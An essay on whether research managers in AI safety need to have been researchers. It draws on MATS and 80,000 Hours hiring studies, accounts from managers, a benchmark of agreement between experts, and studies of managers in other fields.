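# Do AI safety research managers need to be researchers?

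## What AI safety research managers do and why they are hard to find

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, small nonprofits, universities and government bodies. Many of their teams are growing fast and need someone, usually called a research manager, to agree on goals with new members, notice when projects stall, and read drafts. Organisations in the field say they cannot find enough research managers. Some would hire experienced managers from other industries, while others believe only people who have done research can supervise it well.

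Much of the public evidence comes from two organisations, MATS and 80,000 Hours. MATS runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, and each fellow gets a research manager as well as a mentor, who is an established researcher. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, now mostly about AI. Its January 2026 article *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called research management a "substantial bottleneck" and said that good research managers often don't need to be great researchers. The article grew out of a conversation with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, so the two organisations' views on this point are not independent.

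### Three jobs that share a title

At a fellowship, a research manager is mainly a coach. MATS's *Research Manager*, a recruitment notice from October 2026, describes a manager who talks to fellows and mentors to learn what each project needs, comments on papers, runs meetings, and makes sure there is a workable plan for finishing the project. The manager also puts fellows in touch with experts and advises them on their careers. Some managers have become co-authors of the papers they supported.

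The entry requirements are broad. MATS asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, some familiarity with basic ideas about catastrophic AI risk, and two to five years in any mix of project management, people management, research management ("not necessarily technical"), mentoring, policy work and technical research. Someone who has managed projects for four years but never run an experiment can therefore apply. A PhD and experience in AI safety research are desirable but not required. MATS would like to hear from coaches, team managers and engineering product managers, among others.

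According to the notice, MATS also lets its managers specialise, and one specialism is "theory", which includes giving informed feedback on research direction. A manager who chooses it does some of a mentor's work. Promotion, however, leads away from research. A senior manager starts with a team of three or four research managers, which supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows, according to MATS's December 2025 notice, *Senior Research Manager*. MATS asks candidates for the senior role for three years of management and two years in a technical industry, but not for research experience.

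The line manager of a laboratory team has more responsibility than a manager of fellows. Fellows leave after a few months and have a mentor throughout, while a line manager answers for employees' output over years, and usually for their hiring and promotion too. Laboratories differ on whether the line manager also chooses the research. Google keeps managing people somewhat separate from choosing research, while Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, was looking in 2024 for a manager with experience in a research or engineering environment.

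The research lead, called a mentor at MATS, is a senior researcher who supervises juniors and decides what the team investigates. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, asked more than ten hiring managers about their needs and drew up composite profiles of the people they wanted. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the research lead as a recognised expert with publications who can take a study from scoping the question to communicating the findings, so anyone who fits the profile must have been a researcher.

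People in the field often conflate these jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports a lack of senior researchers "who could mentor the juniors, e.g., as research managers". Its later remark that one need not be a great researcher to be a great research manager may also be true, but it is about different people.

### Four things a manager might need to know

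"Research background" is just as vague. It can mean at least four things, and a person may have some but not others.

Field context is knowledge of AI safety's aims, organisations and disputes. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide from July 2026, explains that employers care about it so much because senior employees have to understand why a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend money and weigh risks differently from an ordinary charity. An operations director can learn all of this from reading and conversation and still not understand a researcher's explanation of why a training run failed.

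Technical literacy is the ability to follow that explanation and ask useful questions about it. A product manager from a software company who has never designed an experiment might well ask a fellow which result would prove the hypothesis wrong, or whether a simpler test would be enough.

Hands-on research experience means having run a study, dealt with results that made no sense, and written up the work. A fellow who has spent three months on a project that a mentor specified has some of this experience, but may still have no idea what to investigate next. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

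Such a fellow lacks research taste, the judgement needed to pick promising questions, scope projects and know when to stop. A large part of the dispute about managers is whether anyone can acquire taste without doing research first.

In these terms, MATS requires its research managers to have basic field context, and benefits when they also have technical literacy. The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot want a research lead who has all four.

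### The evidence of a shortage

MATS has studied the field's hiring needs twice. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff held 31 anonymous interviews of half an hour to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Kidd later said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that they had looked for the most senior safety person they could get at every organisation that was hiring.

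MATS derived three types of talent from these interviews. Connectors start research agendas by turning theoretical arguments about AI risk into something a team can test. Iterators, who make up most of the field, run the experiments within an agenda. Amplifiers make other people more productive by managing and communicating. MATS's description of an Amplifier includes enough technical ability to be useful as a researcher. Yet MATS reported in the same study that organisations often succeed in hiring Amplifiers who have had little contact with AI safety.

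Demand for Amplifiers depended on an organisation's size. Organisations with fewer than ten staff seldom wanted one, because they were short of money and the founders could usually manage people themselves. By about twenty staff, founders could no longer do this alone, and the organisation needed someone to manage people and projects more than it needed another source of research ideas. Organisations of 10 to 30 staff therefore ranked Amplifiers above Iterators, while the safety teams at the large AI companies, which had long backlogs of experiments, ranked Iterators higher.

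One of the study's authors roughly estimated that a single manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. If the manager gets credit for about half of the team's output, an assumption nobody has measured, the manager is "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees. This holds only if the organisation could not have taken those people on otherwise and can find them once the manager is in place. The ratio is close to what interviewees were asking for. Many said they wanted something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. There are fewer outside vacancies than this suggests, because many organisations promote their managers from within.

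Some laboratory managers already supervise far more than five to ten people. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 reports each, and that he believed one person in Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making models behave as intended, had 18. These figures are an outsider's recollections and should not carry much weight, but they fit his explanation of why well-funded teams turn people away. Each new hire adds to the load of a manager who has no time left, so the team looks for people who can soon manage others. Kidd also said that Anthropic's team was tripling in size every year. To keep the same number of reports per manager at that rate, a team must also triple its managers every year, and promotion from within is unlikely to keep up.

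In the second study, from the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He presented the result as a synthesis of impressions, not as quantitative findings. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, so the observations about governance rest on fewer interviews. The main complaint was a lack of senior people who can supervise and mentor. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision and reject the rest, even when they have the money to hire more.

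Teichman also found rising demand for Amplifiers, especially in governance and policy. A majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the day-to-day running of experiments. Kidd, who shared this expectation about AI, predicted on the podcast that Amplifiers would probably be the type most in demand within a year or two. Both forecasts could be right, but an organisation that trains people would act on them differently.

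Surveys are the other kind of evidence, but they provide limited information about research managers. 80,000 Hours cited two surveys in July 2026, its own and one by a grantmaker, as showing that organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts. Its examples included chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, heads of operations, and senior people who manage staff or programmes. It gave no figures for either survey. Its own survey is most likely the one reported in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), in which 38 leaders of AI safety organisations answered questions about hiring. Their list of hard-to-find people includes chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field, but not research managers.

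Job advertisements have a similar limit. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board. For leadership posts, employers most often wanted management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy skills, and research skills mattered little. But many leadership posts don't involve supervising research, and advertisements don't show whether the skills employers want are hard to find.

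The specific claim that research managers are scarce therefore rests mainly on testimony, much of which can be traced to MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that most of its review depends heavily on Kidd and MATS and may be biased in ways that are difficult to predict. MATS employs research managers and recruits them continually, so it knows the market unusually well but also has a reason to want more applicants. The shortage is probably real, since many people in different positions complain of something like it, but its size is unknown.

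According to 80,000 Hours, research managers are hard to find because the job calls for management experience, strong interpersonal skills and some familiarity with the research, and people who care enough about AI safety to gain that familiarity generally want to be researchers themselves. The field also encourages them to choose research. Technical posts typically pay better than generalist ones, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and research fellowships, which expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, select strongly for research skills. Experienced managers from outside the field often fail early in the application process because they cannot show that they understand it, and their careers and families leave them little time to learn.

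### Managers or supervisors?

The two MATS studies describe different shortages. MATS began the 2024 study to check a claim often repeated in the field, that AI safety lacks research leadership, and found it only partly accurate. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations whose leaders had run out of time, and even there, people skills were often more important than new research ideas. Those organisations lacked managers. In late 2025, interviewees for the second study were asking for senior researchers with the standing and judgement to supervise juniors.

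A good project manager from another industry could directly relieve the first of these shortages. They would ease the shortage of senior researchers only to the extent that they took over the parts of supervision that don't need research judgement, giving each senior researcher time to supervise another junior or two. Neither study measured how much of supervision those parts make up.

Kidd said Amplifiers are hard to hire because organisations want great people managers "who also have the requisite research experience", which he compared to trying to hit two bullseyes. Each added requirement shrinks the pool of candidates, so part of the shortage comes from how employers define the job.

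Whether a research manager needs to be a researcher depends on the job. A research lead does, almost by definition. MATS doesn't require its own fellowship managers to be researchers, but its hiring criteria show only whom it will consider, not how well those people do the job. The question is hardest to answer for line managers in laboratories, who may work with a research lead or be expected to act as one.

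## The case for hiring managers who are not researchers

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. This alone doesn't rule out a need for research experience, since someone who ran unremarkable studies for five years is not a great researcher but knows what to do when an experiment fails. However, 80,000 Hours also wrote that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all make excellent research managers, and an executive coach may never have run an experiment. It still said the work requires "some familiarity with AI safety research", so on this view a manager needs some understanding of the research but not a research career.

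80,000 Hours has held some version of this view since 2013, when its *Bringing it all together* drew mostly on a conversation with Sean O hEigeartaigh. He had been academic project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute in Oxford, where his job included raising money, managing budgets, running events, and deciding which of the department's projects should come first. He thought the job took roughly the same skills as a similar one in business. 80,000 Hours concluded that either research or management experience was probably crucial, and advised readers to get a PhD, some management experience, or both. It also expected managers to be able to understand the research. O hEigeartaigh had learned to manage by running an arts organisation, and he had research training from a PhD in genomics, which was outside the institute's subject.

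The later pages changed the advice only slightly. 80,000 Hours' *Research management*, a short page from 2021, added that some managers help to set an organisation's strategy, but that these managers have usually been researchers. In its July 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours wrote that managers typically need some knowledge of the research they oversee, though less than the researchers have. The evidence for this advice is fairly thin. 80,000 Hours relied on one conversation in 2013 and one with Kidd in January 2026, and described its 2021 work as a "shallow investigation". It investigated more thoroughly for the July review, but mainly to learn about chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and recruiters.

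The case for hiring outsiders depends on three premises. The first is that most of a research manager's work doesn't require research judgement, since otherwise an outsider couldn't do it. The second is that good managers are easier to find outside the field, since otherwise there would be little reason to look there. The third is that outsiders can learn what they lack in a reasonable time.

### Most of the work is not research judgement

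Cameron Holmes studied aerospace engineering and then spent ten years as a technical product manager in London, building analytics platforms for financial markets. Holmes became a research manager at MATS at the start of 2025 and worked mostly with fellows who were continuing their projects after the main programme.

MATS managers sometimes describe their strengths by dividing 15 points among the main parts of the job. Cameron Holmes, in *About my Job*, gave six points to people management, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching. Research supervision means advising fellows on which experiments to run and whether their direction is workable and serves the aims of AI safety. The other 11 points, or 73%, went to skills a manager could have learned in almost any industry.

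The points show managers' relative strengths, because everyone has the same 15 to allocate. They don't measure how managers divide their hours, so 73% of the work isn't necessarily free of research judgement. Other MATS managers have allocated their points very differently. Holmes, after a decade in product management, gave more points to research supervision than to project management, which counts slightly against the premise.

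Holmes's description of the meetings is better evidence. A manager can often help while discussing a project only in the abstract, as "The Project With Alice", by asking the fellow what they should do first, how the collaboration is going, or what they are least sure about. Holmes found that this didn't always require deep technical understanding. But Holmes warned that a manager who is supportive but not critical enough early on can let a fellow drift into experiments that teach them nothing. A manager can catch some of these experiments with a general question, such as what the fellow would conclude if the result came out the other way, but others will look sensible to anyone who doesn't know the methods. When a reader asked what would-be managers should check about themselves, Holmes answered that they should know the field's research well enough to see where a project fits, and should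 want to stay up to date.

A second MATS manager, writing after six months in the job, prefers to call the role research coaching. By default, each fellow meets their mentor for half an hour a week, and they discuss only the research. The coach helps with everything else, including missed goals, conflicts with colleagues, job applications and poor sleep. The manager thinks a coach must enjoy helping people but doesn't need to want to do research. The manager doesn't enjoy doing research and would rather learn a little about many projects.

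This manager did not want to do research, but had led a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and had worked as a teaching assistant on technical courses. Most project managers from other industries would have much less preparation.

Both managers describe coaching jobs in which a mentor directs the research, so their experience is weak evidence about running a laboratory team. They also judge their own performance without reporting what the fellows thought of it.

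Other people at MATS have set stricter requirements. In a recruitment post with contributions from three current and former managers, MATS told applicants that they needed "relevant domain knowledge and research experience" and that being friendly and supportive was not enough. All three had this background. Daniel Filan did a PhD in AI, Jeffrey Heninger worked on nuclear fusion, and Avery Griffin had been a researcher in the MATS programme. That requirement is hard to reconcile with MATS's October 2026 notice, which lists AI safety research experience as merely desirable. But even in that notice, MATS told applicants that they might join a fellow's research team in a supporting role.

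Heninger's account suggests how both could be right. Some fellows most need a manager who will go into the details of their topic, while others need help with scheduling or someone to talk to about the strain of an intensive programme. An outsider could manage a fellow who needs help with scheduling, as long as MATS assigns fellows with technical problems to someone else. The premise is therefore easier to defend for a team of managers with different strengths than for an organisation that can afford only one manager.

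MATS fellows estimate, on average, that research management lets them get 18% more done during the programme. Filan multiplied this by about six fellows per manager and concluded that a manager adds roughly as much as one extra fellow, if the estimates can be taken at face value, which Filan thought "plausible but not obvious". 80,000 Hours did a similar calculation in 2013 with made-up figures, in which a manager who made ten researchers 15% more productive added the work of one and a half researchers. These calculations support hiring managers, but they don't show which ones to hire. The 18% is an average over all of MATS's managers, and testing whether managers need research experience would require separate figures for those with and without it.

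### Good managers are easier to find outside the field

In its 2024 study, MATS judged that people with management and communication skills were common in the general population but much rarer among AI safety professionals. Business training already produces such people, and their skills transfer fairly well between fields. Within AI safety, too few technical staff were moving into management to meet the demand. This is consistent with the explanation from 80,000 Hours that people drawn to the field would rather do research than manage it.

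Some of the people MATS interviewed worked at growing organisations that wanted an Amplifier. They would also have liked that person to have strong research vision and taste, but had noticed that candidates with those qualities tended to be less willing to compromise. The job required collaborative skills, while taste was a bonus because the existing leaders could supply it. So they looked mainly for people with strong soft skills and some familiarity with AI safety, and worried less about research vision.

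The apparent conflict between taste and willingness to compromise may partly result from how candidates are selected. Suppose the two qualities are unrelated among people in general, and an organisation interviews only candidates who are strong in at least one of them. Every candidate with poor taste will then be good at compromise, so the two qualities will seem to conflict among the candidates it interviews. The evidence for the conflict is also limited to the impressions of several of the 31 interviewees, and nobody measured either quality. An employer who needs both may have to search longer, but has no strong reason to think that good researchers make stubborn managers.

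The supply of managers outside the field is also smaller than it looks, because they must want the job and accept the pay. O hEigeartaigh complained in 2013 that universities, with their fixed salary scales, lost good project managers to business. Pay in AI safety has risen since then, but 80,000 Hours warned in July 2026 that people with this experience might earn more elsewhere. Some of its advisers suggest treating the move as an "impact sabbatical", a few years on a lower salary before returning to the private sector.

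Employers seem to have more trouble identifying good outsiders than attracting them. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and a hiring manager elsewhere regularly saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance. Other employers tested applicants with impressive records in operations and were disappointed. None of these examples concerns research managers specifically.

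Another way to fill the posts is to persuade researchers to manage. In May 2026, a researcher who had managed six groups on a fellowship proposed that researchers without a full-time job work as research managers on contracts of about three months. A typical contract would cover five groups, each with a mentor and three or four junior researchers. In three months the manager would see how five teams work and fail, while a researcher joining projects one at a time would need more than a year to see as many. The manager would also get to know five mentors who might later recommend or hire them. The researcher added that people who had not yet published a first-author paper should usually do so before managing.

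The proposal addresses the problem of motivation by offering management as a step in a research career. The number of potential recruits is also large. If 5% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 took such a contract, fellowships would have 100 to 125 more managers. But the author set out to advertise the advantages and admitted that the comparison with doing research was unfair. Contract managers make no progress on their own research, can lose momentum, and may find the work emotionally tiring.

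A three-month contract suits a fellowship much better than a laboratory, where staff need a manager for years. It also brings in people who know research but may never have managed anyone, and the shortage that 80,000 Hours described is partly a shortage of management experience. Promoting researchers permanently carries a similar risk. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a researcher may become a manager out of duty rather than because the job suits them, and that the organisation then no longer appears to have a vacancy, although it still lacks a good manager. The objection therefore weakens the premise without refuting it, since employers can find managers inside the field but may have to teach them to manage.

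### Outsiders can learn what they lack

Several senior staff at AI safety organisations have told interviewers that, for most posts outside research, a competent senior professional can pick up a working knowledge of the field in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and within weeks this person had learned enough to make it considerably more effective.

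The interviewers had heard from fewer than ten people at that point, most of them in governance or in organisations that train and recruit for the field. These people disagreed about research managers. One argued that even a strong project manager would struggle without some knowledge related to the research. Another thought that anyone senior enough would pick it up in weeks.

A reader who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that weeks were enough, at least without a lot of individual mentoring or teaching materials that don't yet exist. The reader suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards. The reader, who admitted having little management experience, was mainly concerned about what happens when managers are promoted. An accountant may be happy to remain an accountant, but a manager who is promoted will have to make strategic decisions.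 People in AI safety hold very different views of the problem, and a newcomer can reduce these to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them. If the reader is right, a few weeks might prepare someone to coach fellows but not to help run the organisation.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons employers want senior operations and strategy staff to know the field before they arrive. These staff sometimes stand in for the leadership, so they must understand the reasons for its decisions. They will work better and be happier if they believe in the organisation's mission. And much of the field's knowledge is unwritten, and busy colleagues are reluctant to spend time passing it on.

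Only this last reason concerns the speed of learning, and the obstacle is the employer's lack of time rather than the newcomer's lack of ability. Some organisations now run reading groups for new staff, send them to conferences, or give them mentors. But the organisations that most need a manager are likely to have the least time to train one.

Many experienced people are turned away before they can learn on the job. After speaking to dozens of them at conferences, gergo (2025) described the usual pattern in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*. They take an introductory course, decide to change career, and apply for competitive posts. Employers reject them early and without explanation, sometimes for jobs more junior than the ones they already hold. One applied to be chief of staff at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round, and understood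 why only after attending a conference where many people in the field meet.

In gergo's view, these applicants lack field context, including the books, thinkers and vocabulary that insiders take for granted. People can acquire it fairly fast, but gergo expects it to matter more for middle and upper management than for experimental research. If so, employers may want a research manager to know more about the field than the researchers on the team do.

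Some employers ask for less. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, replied to gergo that applicants needn't know the field's jargon, personalities or events, but they must take the risks of AI seriously, including the possibility that very powerful systems will arrive soon, and have thought hard about both. An interviewer can easily mistake a newcomer's unfamiliarity with the jargon for a lack of conviction. A manager can learn the vocabulary in weeks, but a course may not change their beliefs.

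Candidates can also take far longer to prove that they understand the field than to learn it. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months taking courses, attending events and doing unpaid work for two AI safety organisations. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) reported some promising leads but no confirmed paid work. A more senior applicant for a post managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. People with families to support may give up before finishing such a process, however quickly they learn.

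Personal connections matter too. Conor Barnes, who also replied to gergo, estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the movement are made without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. Some older applicants suspect age discrimination. Rejected candidates seldom receive useful feedback, so it is hard to tell whether they lacked context or just didn't know anyone at the organisation.

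Hardly any of these people report being rejected because they had never done research. Most were applying for jobs in operations, communications or general management, where employers would have had little reason to ask about research experience. Their difficulties show that outsiders struggle to get hired, which is a practical problem for anyone who follows 80,000 Hours' advice, but they are not evidence that an outsider would manage research badly.

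The optimists' estimate of a few weeks covers learning about the field, but a research manager must also be able to follow the research. Holmes already had much of that ability from an engineering degree and ten years of experience with technical products. An executive coach might have to start from the beginning. In its 2024 study, MATS estimated that a capable experimentalist from outside AI safety could need six months or more of extra training to do the research. Learning to follow a discussion of it takes less time, but probably more than a few weeks for someone without a technical background.

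## The case for requiring research experience

People who think research managers should have done research worry mainly that a manager who has learned to follow a technical discussion may still not know which researcher is right. They argue that managers make decisions that need research taste, and that people acquire taste only by doing research. If both claims are true, an excellent manager from another industry is the wrong hire, unless a colleague with taste makes those decisions instead.

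### Research taste and how people acquire it

*Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines research taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. But researchers also need taste during a project, when they decide whether to spend another week on a strange result or whether an experiment would settle anything. So a manager who never chooses a research problem may still need it.

Research taste develops slowly because researchers wait a long time to find out whether they were right. A researcher may realise within days that an experiment was badly designed, because the results are impossible to interpret, but may not realise for months that the problem itself was a bad choice. Someone who finishes two projects a year learns from only two such choices in that time. A good mentor shortens the wait, because a junior researcher can guess what the mentor will say about an idea, then ask, and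 learn something from every wrong guess. Published papers are less useful, since few people write up the projects they abandoned.

Research taste doesn't always transfer between fields. A biologist who is excellent at judging which cell experiments are worth a year's work may be poor at judging experiments on language models. An employer who asks only for "research experience" may therefore hire a manager whose experience is in the wrong field.

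### Decisions that need taste

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, can detect when the model is lying. After six weeks, no version of the probe has done better than guessing, and the researcher asks the manager for another month.

The same results could have at least three explanations. The idea may be bad because the model doesn't represent lying in any form a probe could read, in which case the researcher should probably stop. The code may contain a bug, in which case the six weeks of results mean nothing and further experiments will waste time until somebody finds it. Or this may be normal progress, since researchers often rule out a dozen versions of a method before one works.

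A manager who has never done research can still find out a lot by asking questions. They can ask whether the probe has ever worked on something easy, such as telling French text from English. If it fails at that too, a bug is likely. They can also ask whether anybody else has read the code, what the researcher expected to see by week six, what result would persuade them to give up, and whether other teams have tried this and how long it took them. A researcher who can't answer these questions probably needs help more than another month, and a manager can see that without research taste.

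A manager without research experience may not notice when a convincing answer is wrong. Suppose the probe tells French from English perfectly, and the researcher concludes that the code works. A manager who has done research might notice that a separate script labelled the true and false statements, so a mistake in those labels would ruin the lying experiment without affecting the language test. They would ask to read twenty of the labelled statements before discussing anything else. They might also know whether six weeks without a result is unusual in this kind of work. A manager without that experience could ask another researcher, but would first have to realise that the answer needed checking.

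Still, the manager has to hear about the null results. Researchers who expect to get in trouble for them may say only that the project is on track. A manager with superb research taste but a bad temper might not learn about the problem until week ten, when someone who makes bad news easy to deliver could have learned about it in week two.

Hiring also seems to need taste, because the employer has to judge whether a candidate has it. But the organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 gave most weight to having worked with the candidate or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, which they considered far more informative than interviews or even publications. A manager who has never done research can also ask for an endorsement, but they would need to know whose opinion to trust, since these employers found ordinary academic references of little use. The person giving the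 endorsement must also have taste, even if the manager doesn't.

Managers assess existing staff all year, which makes it harder to rely on other people's judgement. A careful study with a null result can look worse than a flawed study with an exciting one. A manager who can't tell which study was done well may promote the wrong person, and the rest of the team will notice.

Managers make more of these decisions in some jobs than in others. At MATS, a fellow's mentor makes most of them rather than the research manager, while the line manager of a laboratory team may make them all. The first premise is therefore much stronger for laboratories than for fellowships.

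Even in laboratories, some teams may now depend less on research taste than they did. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that his team had plenty of ideas and found it harder to implement them. Over the previous year or two, the team had begun to need more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Shah was describing hiring in general, not the hiring of managers. He added that research taste still mattered, because people who implement a safety measure must also design good tests of whether it works.

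If Shah's remark applies to managers too, it favours some outsiders much more than others. MATS's interviewees described implementation at the large AI companies as a separate track from research, requiring software engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry. A former head of engineering might manage such a team well, but an executive coach would find the engineering as hard to judge as the research. A team with more ideas than it can implement must also choose which to pursue, and that takes research taste even when coming up with the ideas doesn't.

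### Does taste come only from doing research?

A direct test of the second premise would compare the judgement of researchers with that of experienced managers who have never done research. The closest study is *TASTE*, in which Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. To do so, they first had to measure how much experienced researchers agree with one another.

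Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often each researcher's preferences between proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion.

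Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion. When such a researcher also scored one proposal at least two points above the other, agreement reached 83%, but this figure comes from fewer than twenty comparisons.

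The benchmark consists of 92 comparisons that meet both conditions, mostly between proposals that answer different questions. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. They call this expert human performance, but it describes how experts do on the clearest cases, since the benchmark excludes close calls.

The recorded discussions help to explain the disagreements. About 28% arose because somebody misread the proposal, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how closely a proposal had to answer the question. Another 9% arose because one researcher didn't know about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. These last two groups, nearly half the total, are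 disagreements about taste itself.

*Two rules for good research taste* describes taste as "deeply personal", which seems right for close calls. Experienced researchers can often agree that one proposal is much better than another, but when the difference is small, one researcher's opinion is a poor guide to another's. An organisation that insists on research experience may therefore get a manager who confidently ends a project that an equally experienced manager would have kept.

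This evidence has limits. Four years is a fairly short research career, and the researchers sometimes scored proposals outside their specialism. One model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out the weaker ones, so the rest may have been hard to tell apart. Agreement also doesn't show that the scores were accurate. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researcher in the minority may sometimes have had the best taste.

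The main limitation of the evidence for the second premise is that only researchers scored the proposals. If experienced project managers agreed with the researchers on the 92 clear cases about as often as other researchers did, it would be hard to argue that taste comes only from doing research. If they did no better than chance, the premise would look much stronger. This experiment would be fairly easy to run, since Baig and colleagues offer the data to AI safety researchers on request.

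Until somebody runs it, "only" looks like the weakest part of the premise. If junior researchers learn from a mentor's reactions to their ideas, a manager who sits in on the same conversations can presumably learn from them too. A manager who supports a dozen projects a year also sees more of them succeed and fail than a researcher who runs two. But the manager sees less of each project. They may hear that a method failed without learning which small decisions caused it, and on a short fellowship they may never learn whether the finished work was useful. A manager could probably pick up some taste by watching, but it is unclear how much.

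### Studies of managers outside AI

Several studies in other fields have examined whether experts make better leaders. None of those described here assigned leaders at random, so their results are correlations. Only some of the studies measure research output.

The closest comparison with a laboratory team is a 1967 study of section heads at a NASA research centre by Frank Andrews and George Farris. Farris (1968) summarised the results in *The Drunkard's Search in Behavioral Science*. Groups were more innovative when their heads had more technical skill. Skill with people made little difference, and administrative skill was associated with less innovation. These results count against hiring a project manager for the role, but Farris gave no effect sizes. He also warned that leaders respond to their groups as well as influencing them. In a later experiment, leaders who were told that their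 group was productive supervised it less closely, and its members found them more supportive. Section heads may likewise do more administration because their groups are struggling.

Farris also reported that groups whose heads lacked these skills were more innovative when the heads gave them more freedom. He concluded that a manager without the skills shouldn't meddle. If he was right, a manager who has never done research could do reasonably well by leaving the research alone, but a manager who has to decide whether to end a project can't do that.

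Two studies by Amanda Goodall measure research output more directly. *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009) followed 55 British universities through national assessments of research quality in 1992, 1996 and 2001. Goodall scored each university's president by how often other scholars had cited the president's work, adjusting for differences between disciplines. The presidents' average score was 13.6 in the five universities that improved most and 3.1 in the five that improved least. Over the nine years, a score ten points higher was associated with gaining two or three more top-rated departments. The relationship was not statistically significant for improvement between 1996 and 2001 alone.

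Goodall found that a university's performance in 1992 didn't predict how highly cited its president would be in 2001, which makes it less likely that successful universities simply attract distinguished scholars. But a university that had already decided to improve its research might have hired a distinguished scholar as part of the plan. The 26 university heads she interviewed suggested several ways a scholar might help, including a better understanding of the work and more credibility with academics. Credibility could matter in AI safety too, since researchers may ignore good advice from a manager they don't respect.

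Heads of department are closer than university presidents to the daily work of research. *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2015) covers 169 heads in 58 American economics departments, and measures output by each department's share of articles in 11 leading journals. When a new head's citations were one standard deviation higher, the later improvement in the department's output was about half a standard deviation greater. The number of papers the head had published didn't predict improvement. This fits the argument about taste fairly well, because citations indicate better than the number of papers whether somebody chose problems other people cared about.

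However, all the department heads were economists with research careers, and the presidents also came from academic disciplines. Both studies compare more successful scholars with less successful ones, so they can't show how a good manager with no research career would have done. They arguably support a stricter requirement than most people in AI safety want, that the manager should have been an outstanding researcher.

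Evidence about ordinary workplaces covers many more people but doesn't measure output. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) used about 27,000 survey responses from young American workers. Workers who gave their supervisor the highest of four competence ratings were nearly one point more satisfied with their jobs, on a four-point scale, than those who gave the lowest. The relationship was weaker, but still clear, among people who stayed in the same job while their rating of the supervisor changed.

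British data from about 1,600 workers, analyzed by Artz and colleagues, suggest that job satisfaction is more strongly linked to whether supervisors know their own jobs well than to whether they could do the worker's job. People often cite the study as evidence that a boss should be able to do the employee's job. Each step up a four-point scale of the supervisor's ability to do the worker's job went with 0.13 more points of job satisfaction, out of seven. When Artz and colleagues considered both measures together, this fell to about 0.06, while the figure for supervisors knowing their own jobs was 0.28. For a research manager, knowing one's own job well might include having taste, but it certainly includes knowing how to manage.

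Some evidence points the other way. *Identifying competencies that predict effectiveness of R&D managers* reports that highly effective managers of research and development differ from typical ones in two competencies, managing groups and sensitivity to other people. The highly effective managers had begun to develop these abilities before they started work. If that is typical, an organisation can't count on a short course to turn a gifted researcher into a good manager.

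Google's Project Oxygen, an internal study of what made the company's managers effective, included technical skill in its original list of eight qualities. People often cite the study against requiring expertise because technical skill came last. But both this study and the one of R&D managers compared people who already had the job. If nearly all of them were technically competent, technical competence couldn't explain why some were better than others, even if nobody could do the job without it.

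Cordero, Farris and DiTomaso found in *Supervisors in R & D laboratories* that the more stimulating people's work environment was, the less their supervisor's technical skills and people skills helped their performance. Many AI safety researchers would probably call their work stimulating, so the choice of manager may matter less than either side assumes.

### How automation changes the question

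AI systems now do much of the coding and experimental work that junior researchers used to do. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that this made judgement more valuable. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and somebody later had to rewrite. A research manager could make the same mistake by approving a plausible analysis that an experienced researcher would have questioned.

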